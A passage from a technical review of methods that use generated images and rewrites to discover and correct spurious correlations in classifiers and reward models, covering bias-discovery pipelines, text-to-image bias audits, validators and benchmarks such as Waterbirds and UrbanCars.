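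The MetaShift result is harder to explain. SAGE pairs each cluster's word only with the class it came from, so it cannot directly prompt for a cat on a bench if every cat in the training set is on a sofa or a bed. The gain may come from greater variety within the existing settings rather than from new combinations.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a rare cluster may reflect only pose or lighting. Under the 1/*N* rule, a cluster of ten badly lit photographs could then receive most of the generated images. The assumption about conspicuous features also makes the method less promising for small cues, such as the metal tokens in chest X-rays, which may have little effect on how the network groups whole images.

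### Exaggerating the bias on purpose

An image generator trained on biased data tends to reproduce the majority pattern, which other pipelines have to work against. *Diffusing DeBias* (DDB, 2025) uses this tendency. It trains a diffusion model on the biased images and their class labels, generates images that mostly follow the bias, and trains a classifier on these alone. This classifier, called the bias amplifier, then guides the training of the final model. (Yazdan Parast and colleagues' inpainting method, also abbreviated DDB, is a different method.)

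Just Train Twice also depends on a biased first model. If that model memorizes the images that break the correlation, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did, it classifies them correctly and its errors no longer reveal the bias. A classifier trained only on generated images has never seen those real images, so it should still misclassify many of them.

*Diffusing DeBias* reports better results than earlier methods on four benchmarks, including methods that use vision-language models. It also reports no loss of performance on unbiased data, which matters when nobody knows whether a dataset is biased. The main drawback is the computing power that diffusion models need.

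The approach doesn't produce a name for the bias, so nobody can check whether the feature is spurious. It also works only if the majority pattern is the unwanted one. In the version of Lin and colleagues' digits where color was the core feature, a bias amplifier would probably learn color and steer the final model away from it, as EIIL did.

### Testing each suspicion with an edit

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), tests whether a model responds to a suspected shortcut before using it to create training data. In the basic version, a person supplies the list of possible edits. A mistake-driven version, MD-PEEL, derives them from the model's failures:

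1. Collect held-out images that the model misclassifies or is unsure about, and training images that it classifies correctly with high confidence. A vision-language model captions both sets.
2. Find concepts that are significantly more common in one set than in the other. A language model merges them into hypotheses about the context, such as water in the background.
3. Turn each hypothesis into a pair of edits, one that adds the feature and one that removes it.
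4. Measure how much each edit changes the model's score, and compare this with the effect of an irrelevant edit.
5. Retrain the model on images with the confirmed edits, and repeat.

Alavi had planned to compare the edits in step 4 with small changes to the pixels, but this test also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. Almost any large edit changes the score of an image that the model was very sure or very unsure about. Using placebos as the comparison removed the false confirmations and kept all the confirmations from the first round, although Alavi introduced it only after seeing the first results. ASPIRE's editing test has no such control, so some of its suspects may reflect flaws in the edited images.

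Alavi tested MD-PEEL with edits from two sources. One was a ready library of exact edits for the benchmarks, which swapped the background, switched a watermark on or off, or swapped the second object. The other was an image generator that followed written instructions. The table gives worst-group accuracies. ShortcutProbe is another method that needs no group labels. In the one-to-one version of Spawrious, each dog breed goes with one background, and in the many-to-many version, several breeds share several backgrounds.

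| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| ShortcutProbe | no | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| MD-PEEL, ready library | no | 93.5% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | no | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
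| DFR | yes | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

The best results came from the prebuilt library, which someone had built with the benchmarks' shortcuts in mind, so the language model only had to choose from a short list that contained the right answers. This shows that a model's mistakes can be used to pick the correct bias from a list, which is much easier than discovering an unlisted one.

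With generated edits, the method beat ERM on four of these five benchmarks, but ShortcutProbe did better on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA. The edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the true background. Editing every Waterbirds training image once at those rates would leave between 56% and 82% of the birds on the matching background, compared with 95% before editing and 50% in a balanced set.

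On CelebA, the method identified gender as the shortcut but failed to use this finding. In one run, the quality check rejected the edit that changed gender and kept an edit about beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two, it rejected every edit, so the method returned the original ERM model. Alavi concludes that the bottleneck is the editor, not the discovery step. But the evidence for discovery is less clear than this suggests. By a keyword test he had specified in advance, the method found the bias on four of the five datasets under a lenient rule and on two under a strict one. The counts differ mostly because the strict rule rejected plurals.

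Alavi also trained a network to generate edits without captions. It learned to paint over the object itself, and CLIP, the validator, accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. This version never improved on ERM by more than the variation between runs.

For text, skipping discovery worked better. Training on all 12 kinds of rewriting gave 64.7% accuracy on HANS, compared with 62.8% for the kinds MD-PEEL selected and 59.0% for ERM. When the possible edits are few and easy to apply, a developer can use them all. These results come from a single-author preprint with a few runs per method, so they need independent confirmation.

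### Searching a reward model for biases

Reward models are easier to test in this way because a language model can edit an answer more reliably than an image generator can edit a photograph. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy in which language models repeatedly propose and test hypotheses about a reward model's biases. The paper's own method also generates training data to correct the biases it finds.

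It uses a smaller language model, the explainer, which reads two answers and suggests why the reward model gave one of them a higher score. Another language model then tests the suggestion by adding the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the suggestion is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", one suggestion was that the reward model favors answers that begin with a direct reply. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and removing the direct reply from the better answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

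He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer suggestions that pass both tests. For one reward model, this raised the share that passed to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's suggestions.

A preference for direct replies is reasonable, so the method needs a way to separate biases from good judgement. He and colleagues take 50 pairs of answers and keep a suggestion only if it passes both tests and the reward model disagreed with people about that pair. If the reward model agreed with people on three quarters of the pairs, this would leave only 12 or 13 from which to find biases. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the remaining suggestions. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the result was a list of six biases:

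- padding an answer without adding substance
- formal or prestigious language
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- assertive wording
- stated uncertainty, such as a confidence range

The last two, assertive wording and stated uncertainty, still require a value judgement. He and colleagues illustrate the first by changing "can expect" to "should expect" in an answer about a model's accuracy, and the second by adding "roughly 80–90% confidence". The user's question gives no basis for that range, so penalizing it is reasonable. But the question does mention a variation of about two points between runs, and repeating this would make an answer more useful. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already penalize expressions of doubt too heavily. Training pairs in which the uncertain answer always loses could make this worse.

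The search is also less open-ended than it may appear, because the instructions for the explainer's first training stage give length, formatting, prestige language and confidence as examples of possible shortcuts. About a fifth of its training examples came from collections designed around reward hacking, including the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues. At least three of the six biases closely match the examples in the instructions.

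To correct a reward model, He and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite rejected answers to show one of the biases, and a separate call to GPT-4o checked that the chosen answer was still better. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 pairs remained from a sample of 500 for each of the six biases. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary preference pairs. They trained a control copy of the reward model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge answers.

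| Reward model and training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 70.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| FsfairX, ordinary pairs | 74.8% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| FsfairX, half targeted pairs | 77.8% | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral, original | 70.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| RM-Mistral, ordinary pairs | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| RM-Mistral, half targeted pairs | 78.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |
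| Skywork, original | 76.9% | 75.8% | 70.7% |
| Skywork, ordinary pairs | 77.6% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Skywork, half targeted pairs | 78.0% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

Without this control, the targeted pairs would seem more effective than they are. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted pairs added 3.1 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork, which started as the strongest of the three models. On JudgeBiasBench they added 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points. Finding the biases therefore seems to help the two weaker reward models, but there is little evidence that it helps the strongest.

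### What benchmarks with one known bias leave out

Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift each have one well-known bias, and UrbanCars has two. A discovery method can do well on them if its captions mention backgrounds and its editor can change them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected a wider variety by starting from mistakes on ordinary questions about images:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
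2. GPT-4o then looked for mistakes that a spurious correlation could explain, and found 1,717.
3. Human annotators reviewed these and accepted 194.
4. For each accepted case, Stable Diffusion produced ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate when the feature was present.

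This left 124 different spurious correlations. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is shining. In another, a model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. In the most common category, which made up 37% of the cases, a conspicuous object or figure drew attention away from the part of the picture that the question was about. A benchmark about backgrounds would not reveal this kind of error.

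The selection also shows how unreliable automatic suggestions can be. People rejected 89% of the mistakes that GPT-4o attributed to spurious correlations, and the test with generated images ruled out more than a third of the rest. The prompt may have contributed, because it described a spurious correlation as the most likely cause. Producing the images cost only about $310, so human review was probably the more demanding step.

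Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, and the best scored 37.9%, slightly below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o scored only 15.3% on the original questions, partly because the researchers selected questions it had answered incorrectly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

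The researchers then fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. A model trained this way might learn to resist misleading features in general, which would avoid the need to find every bias. The table shows accuracy on original questions with unseen correlations and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen correlations | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
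|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Generated images with misleading features | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Both | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Each test used only about 25 original questions, but gains of around 40 points across five different splits are too large to be due to chance. Training on varied examples therefore helped with correlations that weren't in the training data. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points, and mixing in ordinary questions recovered only about half of the loss.

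Yang and colleagues suggest that models depend on shortcuts for some of their normal performance. But the model may instead have learned to reject whatever answer the most obvious feature suggested, because that feature was put in the generated images to suggest a wrong one. Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a language model on majority opinions that were always wrong. Adding images in which the umbrella does mean rain would help distinguish between the two explanations.

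### What someone still has to specify

Bias discovery reduces how much a person has to foresee. Someone who sees "sand" on a list of possible biases for volleyballs can easily judge whether it should matter, even if they would never have thought of it. But other parts of the pipeline now determine which biases can appear on the list.

ASPIRE can only flag things that its captioner mentions, a limitation that Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. A caption for an ordinary photograph is unlikely to mention a faint watermark or the texture that a particular camera leaves in an image. SAGE doesn't rely on words, but its clusters depend on which features the pretrained network represents strongly.

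Another is the filter that protects the core feature. GPT-4 leaves the class out of ASPIRE's list of objects, and the language model in MD-PEEL discards hypotheses about properties of the object. These rules keep the methods from treating the bird itself as a bias, but they also prevent MD-PEEL from acting on a correlation between waterbirds and flight, because wing pose is a property of the bird. Together, the class name and the instruction to ignore the object specify the core feature. For reward models, GPT-5.5 similarly judges which preferences have nothing to do with quality.

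The choice of validation data matters too. Ghosh and colleagues chose the number of suspects per class by comparing results on datasets with group labels, which a developer facing an unknown bias wouldn't have. Luo and colleagues use a generated validation set instead of such labels, so their result depends on whether the clusters correspond to the groups that matter.

Held-out images also determine which mistakes a method can learn from. The Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful because its backgrounds are balanced. If all the available images came from hospitals where a shortcut always worked, a model that relied on it might make no mistakes that revealed it.

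## Errors that generated data brings in, and how they are caught

Generated data can introduce new errors even when every bias has been named in advance. The generator may have learned correlations of its own, its output may look different from real data, and an edit may make unintended changes.

### Correlations that come from the generator

Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often draws water when the prompt asks for a waterbird on land. They report that Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, used very specific prompts to avoid this, such as "photo of a flamingo on pavement". Whoever writes such prompts must know suitable species and backgrounds, and the prompts only help with associations that the writer has noticed.

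Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, look for prompts that seem neutral but produce mostly men, mostly women or mostly people of one race:

1. A small language model, Mistral-7B, extends a prompt such as "A photo of a person working as a" word by word. Its instructions forbid any obvious reference to gender or race.
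2. For each of several possible continuations, the program runs the image generator a few times. A classifier reads the generator's internal activations and estimates the probability that the picture shows, for example, a man.
3. The program keeps the continuations with the highest values of log *P*(*s*) + λ log *p̄* and repeats the process. *P*(*s*) is the probability that the language model gives to prompt *s*, *p̄* is the classifier's average estimate, and λ sets how much the bias counts.

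The tests covered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other researchers had modified to reduce bias, one by fine-tuning and one by adjusting activations during image generation. The table shows the share of men in the generated images.

| Source of the prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned version | Version with adjusted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
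| Language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favor men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Prompt search (λ = 100) | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The 53% in the first row looks balanced only because the stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations in the list cancel out. The fine-tuned version is balanced on prompts of this kind, but the search still found others that gave 76% men. Searching for prompts that produce women was less successful. It reached 66% women in the original model but only 42% in the fine-tuned version, less than the 51% from prompts written by people.

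Small additions to a prompt had large effects on the gender balance of the pictures. Pictures of an "artist" showed men 58% of the time, but adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. Some prompts that the search found are less neutral than intended. One published example mentions "her patient's well-being" and another mentions a red dress, so some of the skew reflects hints that a human reader would also notice.

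These associations matter for training data because developers add context to prompts to make pictures more varied. In Plitsis and colleagues' results, words such as "computer" and "screens" were associated with men, and "library" and "garden" with women. Varying the workplace in pictures of different occupations could therefore make gender predict the occupation again.

This search still requires someone to name gender or race and supply a classifier for it. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MINETHEGAP*, remove that requirement by looking for prompts whose pictures are less varied than the prompt allows. For each prompt, the program generates 15 images and has a language model write 15 more specific versions. For "a photo of a nurse", these might specify a man, an older woman or a nurse outdoors. CLIP then measures the similarity *Sᵢⱼ* between version *i* and image *j*, and the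 score is

½ [*Q*(max_*j* *Sᵢⱼ*) + *Q*(max_*i* *Sᵢⱼ*)] / mean(*S*).

The first term measures how well each of the 15 versions matches its closest image and takes the fourth-lowest value, which is what *Q* stands for. If none of the images shows a man, the versions that mention one have only weak matches, and the term is low. The second term is low when there are images that match none of the versions. A lower score therefore means more bias. In each round, the program keeps the five prompts with the lowest scores, has the language model write two variations of each, and adds five new prompts at random.

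On images of different occupations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the gender imbalance in US employment statistics. An earlier method that measured gender and race directly reached 0.68. But Cohen and colleagues chose CLIP after trying two other image-text models, which gave 0.63 and 0.62, so the advantage may be partly luck. Human judgements also supported the score. Most participants found the images for prompts found by the search less biased than those for random prompts in only 4 of 40 comparisons.

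Missing variety in the setting was the most frequent category the search found, so most of its findings would not appear on a checklist of social biases. FLUX, for example, always showed a playing dog on grass and often gave nurses face masks, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew most of its nurses in shades of gray. Limited variety becomes a spurious correlation in a training set if the generator has different defaults for different classes. If it put dogs on grass and cats on sofas, a classifier trained on its pictures could learn the setting instead of the animal.

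The newest of the four generators tested, FLUX.1 Schnell, was the most biased by this score, and the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.4, was the least. Bias also increased with guidance strength, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. A developer who raises it to get a waterbird onto land may therefore get less variety in everything the prompt doesn't specify. The score can't detect a missing variation that the language model didn't list, or a visual detail to which CLIP is insensitive.

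### Correcting the generator's training distribution

Instead of searching for bad prompts, a developer can change what the generator learns. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, consider generators that receive a label and an attribute, such as the bird type and the background. Combinations that are rare in the training data tend to come out distorted. They want the generator to work as if label and attribute had been independent, so they give each training example the weight

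*w* = *P*(label) / *P*(label | attribute).

In Waterbirds, 23.2% of the images show waterbirds, but only 1.6% of the images with a land background do. An image of a waterbird on land would therefore have a weight of about 14.7, and an image of a waterbird on water about 0.27.

Training a diffusion model from scratch with such weights is expensive, so they fine-tune an existing one. As described earlier, a diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε that someone has added to an example. If the existing model predicts ε₀, the fine-tuned model learns to predict

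ε₀ + *w*(ε − ε₀).

The proof that this weighting reduces the error requires weights below 2, so larger weights are capped at 1.9. This would remove most of the correction for waterbirds on land. From the formula, we calculate that if the network could fit the new target exactly, a share (1 − *w*)² of the existing model's avoidable squared error would remain. That share is 81% at a weight of 1.9 and zero at a weight of 1, which is ordinary training. The guarantee is therefore weak for the rarest combinations, and any advantage over ordinary training must come from which examples the network fits more closely when it cannot fit them all exactly.

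In an artificial dataset shaped like a rolled-up sheet, the fine-tuning method reduced the median distance between generated and true examples from 4.79 to 3.66 for unseen combinations. Weighted training from scratch gave 3.77 but took 100 to 200 epochs, compared with 40 for fine-tuning. In an easier dataset, the methods differed little.

Sakurai and Yamanishi also used generated examples to train a classifier that predicts who will pass the US bar exam. The gap in false positive rates between white and non-white candidates fell from 51.1 to 43.7 points, but repeating misclassified examples reduced it to 30.5. For online comments, the generated examples reduced the gap between comments that mention Black people and those that don't from 8.2 to 4.6 points, while repeating misclassified examples increased it to 11.9. These figures come from a single run, and the generator produced tables and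 numerical representations of text, not images or readable comments. The method also assumes that the data records every attribute responsible for the bias, so it can correct an association only after someone has identified and labelled it.

### When looking generated becomes a cue

Even a generator with no unwanted associations can leave traces in its pictures, such as unusual textures or a dog with three toes. These traces can bring the original bias back if generated images mostly fill the rare groups. The table breaks down the balanced version of Waterbirds from the first section by image source.

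| Background and source | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Share of waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, real | 3,498 | 56 | 1.6% |
| Land, generated | 0 | 1,001 | 100% |
| Water, real | 184 | 1,057 | 85.2% |
| Water, generated | 3,314 | 0 | 0% |
| Land, total | 3,498 | 1,057 | 23.2% |
| Water, total | 3,498 | 1,057 | 23.2% |

Across the real and generated images combined, the background doesn't predict the type of bird. But a model that can recognize generated images can predict waterbirds on water and landbirds on land in real images, and the reverse in generated ones. This rule is right for 8,870 of the 9,110 images (97.4%) and wrong for the same 240 real images that a classifier using only the background got wrong in the original training set. On real test images, its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

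Generating the same number of images for every group removes the correlation between background and label among the generated images, but not among the real ones. Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding generated images to a biased dataset can't make the label independent of the background and the source (real or generated) taken together. Their theorem doesn't cover removing real images. It also doesn't show how much a model will rely on the combination of background and source, which depends on how easily it can tell real images from generated ones.

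The remedy in *From Fake to Real* is to keep the two sources apart:

1. Generate the same number of images for every group and train the whole network on them.
2. Continue training on the real images alone, either with ERM or with a method such as GroupDRO.

Each stage uses only generated images or only real ones, so whether an image looks generated can't help predict its label. But the real images are still biased, and the second stage can teach the network the original shortcut. The method relies on the network keeping much of what it learned in the first stage.

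Qraitem and colleagues tested this on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background correlates with the class. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over training sets in which 95% to 99.9% of each class had the usual background.

| Training data | Real test images | Generated test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | – |
| Generated only | 51.2% | – |
| Real, with generated images filling the rare groups | 59.5% | 68.7% |
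| Real, with a balanced generated set added | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Real first, then generated | 59.6% | – |
| Generated first, then real | 72.6% | 89.2% |

Training on the generated images first and then on the real ones was 13 points better than the best mixture. The reverse order did no better than filling the rare groups, so keeping the two sources separate does not by itself explain the gain. Qraitem and colleagues suspect that a network trained last on generated images fits them too closely.

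Across the three datasets, the two-stage method with ERM averaged 70.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 52.6% for adding a balanced generated set to the real data. Combining that mixture with methods such as GroupDRO raised the 52.6% to 69.0%. To remove the new cue, these methods have to treat real and generated images as separate groups, which doubles the number of groups and leaves some with very few examples.

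Another experiment used CelebA-HQ, where the task was to recognize smiles and gender was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images. Pretraining on generated images with the same imbalance as the real ones raised it to 69.6%, so part of the benefit doesn't come from balance. Pretraining on balanced images raised it to 82.3%. Images generated from prompts that didn't mention gender gave 77.6%, about 80% of the gain from balanced images. Qraitem and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to Stable Diffusion's own gender imbalance. This suggests that a generator can help against a bias that nobody named, provided that bias is weaker in the generated images than in the real data.

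Basu and colleagues got weaker results when they ran the method on their benchmarks. It raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 69.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 68.9% on CelebA, with blond hair as the label. When only one CelebA image in a thousand broke the correlation, the method reached 22.8%, below the 31.7% for standard training (ERM). Their own approach, which retrains only the last layer on real images, reached 77.1% in the same setting with images generated from prompts alone, but it also used a different loss and a filter.

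They argue that fine-tuning the whole network needs extensive tuning to keep the bias from returning. The settings in *From Fake to Real* support this explanation. For the second stage, the paper often selected learning rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, which change the network very slowly.

### Telling the model which pixels are synthetic

If a program edits only the background, the signs of editing are in the background too. A model that ignores the background can't use those signs as a cue. Nagano and colleagues apply this idea with a penalty that discourages a model from relying on anything outside the object.

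For pictures edited by an image generator, they estimate the mask in two steps. First, they compare each pixel (*u*, *v*) of the original image *x* and the edited image *x̃*, averaging the difference over the *C* color channels:

*D*(*u*, *v*) = (1/*C*) Σ_*c* |*x̃*_{*uvc*} − *x*_{*uvc*}|.

The method then sets a threshold automatically for each image, treats the pixels above it as edited, and applies the penalty to them. No one has to label these pixels, but the method assumes that the generator left the object unchanged. If the generator repainted the bird's feet, the mask would count them as background and the penalty would train the model to ignore them.

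Moderate errors in the mask had little effect on the method's accuracy. Enlarging or shrinking the object region by 30% lowered accuracy on Waterbirds from 81.8% to 81.2% or 81.4%, a drop smaller than the usual variation between runs. In a separate test on locating birds in pictures, the score was 62.3% without a mask, 65.1% with the correct mask and 60.5% with a random one, so a badly wrong mask can be worse than none.

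The gains on two other datasets were much smaller than the 9 points reported earlier for Waterbirds. Adding the penalty to the same generated images raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.4% on iWildCam and from 71.7% to 72.0% on CUB, a collection of 200 bird species without a planted background bias.

The penalty also doesn't suit every kind of edit. Methods like Diffusion Driven Balancing keep the real background and repaint the animal, so the generator's traces are on the animal itself. A model can't ignore those pixels and still recognize the animal. Training on generated and real images in separate stages avoids this limitation because it doesn't need a mask.

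### Edits that change more than the listed feature

Mouli and colleagues write the ideal edit as a draw from *P*(*X*(*Z* = *z*′) | *X* = *x*). This is the distribution of what a text *x* would have been if a spurious feature *Z*, such as its length, had taken the value *z*′. Everything that doesn't depend on *Z* should therefore stay the same, but real edits rarely achieve this. The program that added diseases to chest X-rays also enlarged the heart in many of them, and a language model that shortens an answer may also correct its spelling and make its tone more formal.

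Unintended changes made during rewriting distort measurements. *RATE* (2024) estimates how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute, such as length, when rewrites are imperfect. It rewrites each text twice, so that both sides of the comparison contain the same kinds of rewriting error.

Suppose a reward model scores a long answer with some spelling mistakes at 4.0. Length is worth 1.0 point and correct spelling 0.5, and the language model fixes the spelling whenever it rewrites anything.

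| Version | Length | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | long | mistakes | 4.0 |
| First rewrite | short | correct | 3.5 |
| Second rewrite | long | correct | 4.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that length is worth only 0.5 points, because the better spelling offsets half of the effect. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value of 1.0. This example assumes that the side effect is the same whether the language model lengthens or shortens an answer. If the model also added empty phrases only when it lengthened an answer, comparing the two rewrites would still give the wrong value.

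The second rewrite can also be used to check the editor, an idea *RATE* credits to Nikolaos Ignatiadis. The original and the second rewrite are both long, so they would get the same score if the editor were perfect. The difference of 0.5 shows that something other than length changed, even if nobody thought to check the spelling. But an editor that changed nothing would also pass this test, so someone still has to confirm that the first rewrite is shorter.

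Training data can have the same problem as measurements. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models by comparing two GPT-4o rewrites, but to correct the models they paired an original winning answer with a GPT-4o rewrite of the losing one. In those pairs, signs of GPT-4o's style appear only in the losing answer, so a reward model could learn to penalize that style instead of the jargon or vagueness. Rewriting the winning answer as well, without adding the bias, would give both answers the same style. The Waterbirds table shows the same problem in images, since among images with the same background, whether an image was generated predicted its label.

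### How validators work and how often they fail

A validator has to check whether the listed feature changed, whether the core feature is still present, and whether anything else changed. Most validators are built for only one or two of these checks.

The CLIP filter of Basu and colleagues shows how a validator can miss a frequent error, in this case a wrong background. The filter compares each image with a description of its class that leaves out the background, so a waterbird on a lake can score well even though the prompt specified land. The filter also compares each image with the average real image of its group, which could lower this picture's rank because the average waterbird on land has no lake behind it. But Basu and colleagues dropped that comparison in the setting where almost no real examples of the rare groups remained.

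The filter also keeps the best 75% of the images regardless of their quality. If half of the images meant to show waterbirds on land have water in the background, a third of the images kept would still have water, even with a perfect ranking. These images still show waterbirds, so their labels are correct and they aren't false accepts, but they strengthen the correlation they were supposed to break. A fixed standard would avoid this but would require generating more images to replace the rejected ones.

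Other pipelines, such as Diffusion Driven Balancing, check the generated data with a classifier trained on the real data, but this classifier may rely on the same shortcut that the new data is meant to remove. A vision-language model or a language model can check more specific properties, such as whether an image contains water or whether a premise still implies a hypothesis.

People can check all three conditions in principle, but their time is expensive. They are most useful when they have relevant training, like the radiologists who assessed the edited chest X-rays.

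Few studies measure how often validators are wrong, and those that do count different things. In Alavi's experiments, CLIP accepted most of the edits that had painted over the object. With a different editor, most of the accepted images still had the old type of background. Radiologists found nearly all of the edited X-rays realistic, but some lacked the requested disease, so testing whether an image looks real does not test whether it shows what the prompt asked for.

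The share of bad examples that reaches the training set depends on the generator as well as the validator. Let *g* be the share of generated examples that are good, *a* the share of good ones that the validator accepts and *b* the share of bad ones it accepts. The share of bad examples among those accepted is then

(1 − *g*)*b* / [*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*].

If 70% of the generated examples are good and the validator accepts 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, 11.9% of the accepted examples are bad. Requiring a second validator with the same error rates to agree would reduce this to 4.1%, but only if the two err independently. Two language models trained on similar text may well fail on the same examples, and the second would then catch few of the bad examples that the first accepted.

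When a group is rare, even a modest error rate in the generated data can produce more mislabelled examples than there are real ones. If 10% of the 1,001 generated waterbirds on land showed landbirds, the training set would contain about 100 mislabelled examples of this group but only 56 real ones. The next section covers how many such errors training can tolerate.

A human audit of accepted examples can put an upper limit on the error rate. If auditors check *n* randomly chosen examples and find no errors, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is below 0.05. For 100 examples, the limit is about 3%. If they split those 100 checks evenly among four groups, the limit for any one group rises to about 11%, because each group gets 25 checks. Auditors should therefore take most of their sample from the groups that depend most on generated data.

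## What happens when the list of biases is incomplete or wrong

Even a perfect validator checks only for the listed biases. If the list omits a shortcut, the generated data leaves it in place, and the trained model may rely on it more than before. If the list includes a feature that carries real information, the model learns to ignore evidence it needs.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

To study the first of these errors, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious features, the background and a nearby object. Urban cars include sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars include trucks and vans. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background such as an alley, and 95% appear next to an urban object such as a fireplug. Country cars appear in the same proportions on forest or field roads and next to cows or horses.

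The two correlations are independent within each class, so both cues match the car in 90.25% of the training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Each class has 4,000 training images, including 10 in which neither cue matches. The test set contains every combination equally often.

Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images with both cues reversed, so a model's reliance on one of them can grow unnoticed. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps, each calculated as the accuracy on images with the given cues reversed minus the accuracy on the usual mixture of images. The table shows these gaps for two methods given labels for one shortcut or both, and for ERM, which received no shortcut labels during training.

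| Method | Shortcuts labeled | Accuracy, usual mixture | Gap, background reversed | Gap, object reversed | Gap, both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO | both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
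| Subsampling | object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

In every row with one labeled shortcut, the gap for that shortcut shrank and the gap for the other more than doubled. With subsampling, for example, this happens because the method discards images until the background no longer predicts the class, but the second object still matches the car in about 95% of the remaining images. The second object then becomes the most useful easy cue.

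Even so, the gap with both cues reversed shrank in every row. An incomplete list made these models better on the hardest images and worse on some of the easier ones. Labeling both shortcuts avoided this trade-off, but subsampling would then keep only 80 images, 10 in each of eight groups, which explains the low accuracy of 71.1%.

Methods that infer the shortcut from an early model had the same problem. After one epoch, ERM's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. When Just Train Twice used the mistakes from the first epoch, it reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but increased the object gap to 13.3. With mistakes from the second epoch, the background gap rose to 23.3 points and the object gap fell to 5.3. Alavi rebuilt the dataset and found a similar pattern, with gaps of 1.2 points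 for the background and 16.4 for the object, compared with 8.3 and 10.1 for ERM.

### Watermarks, textures and backgrounds in ImageNet

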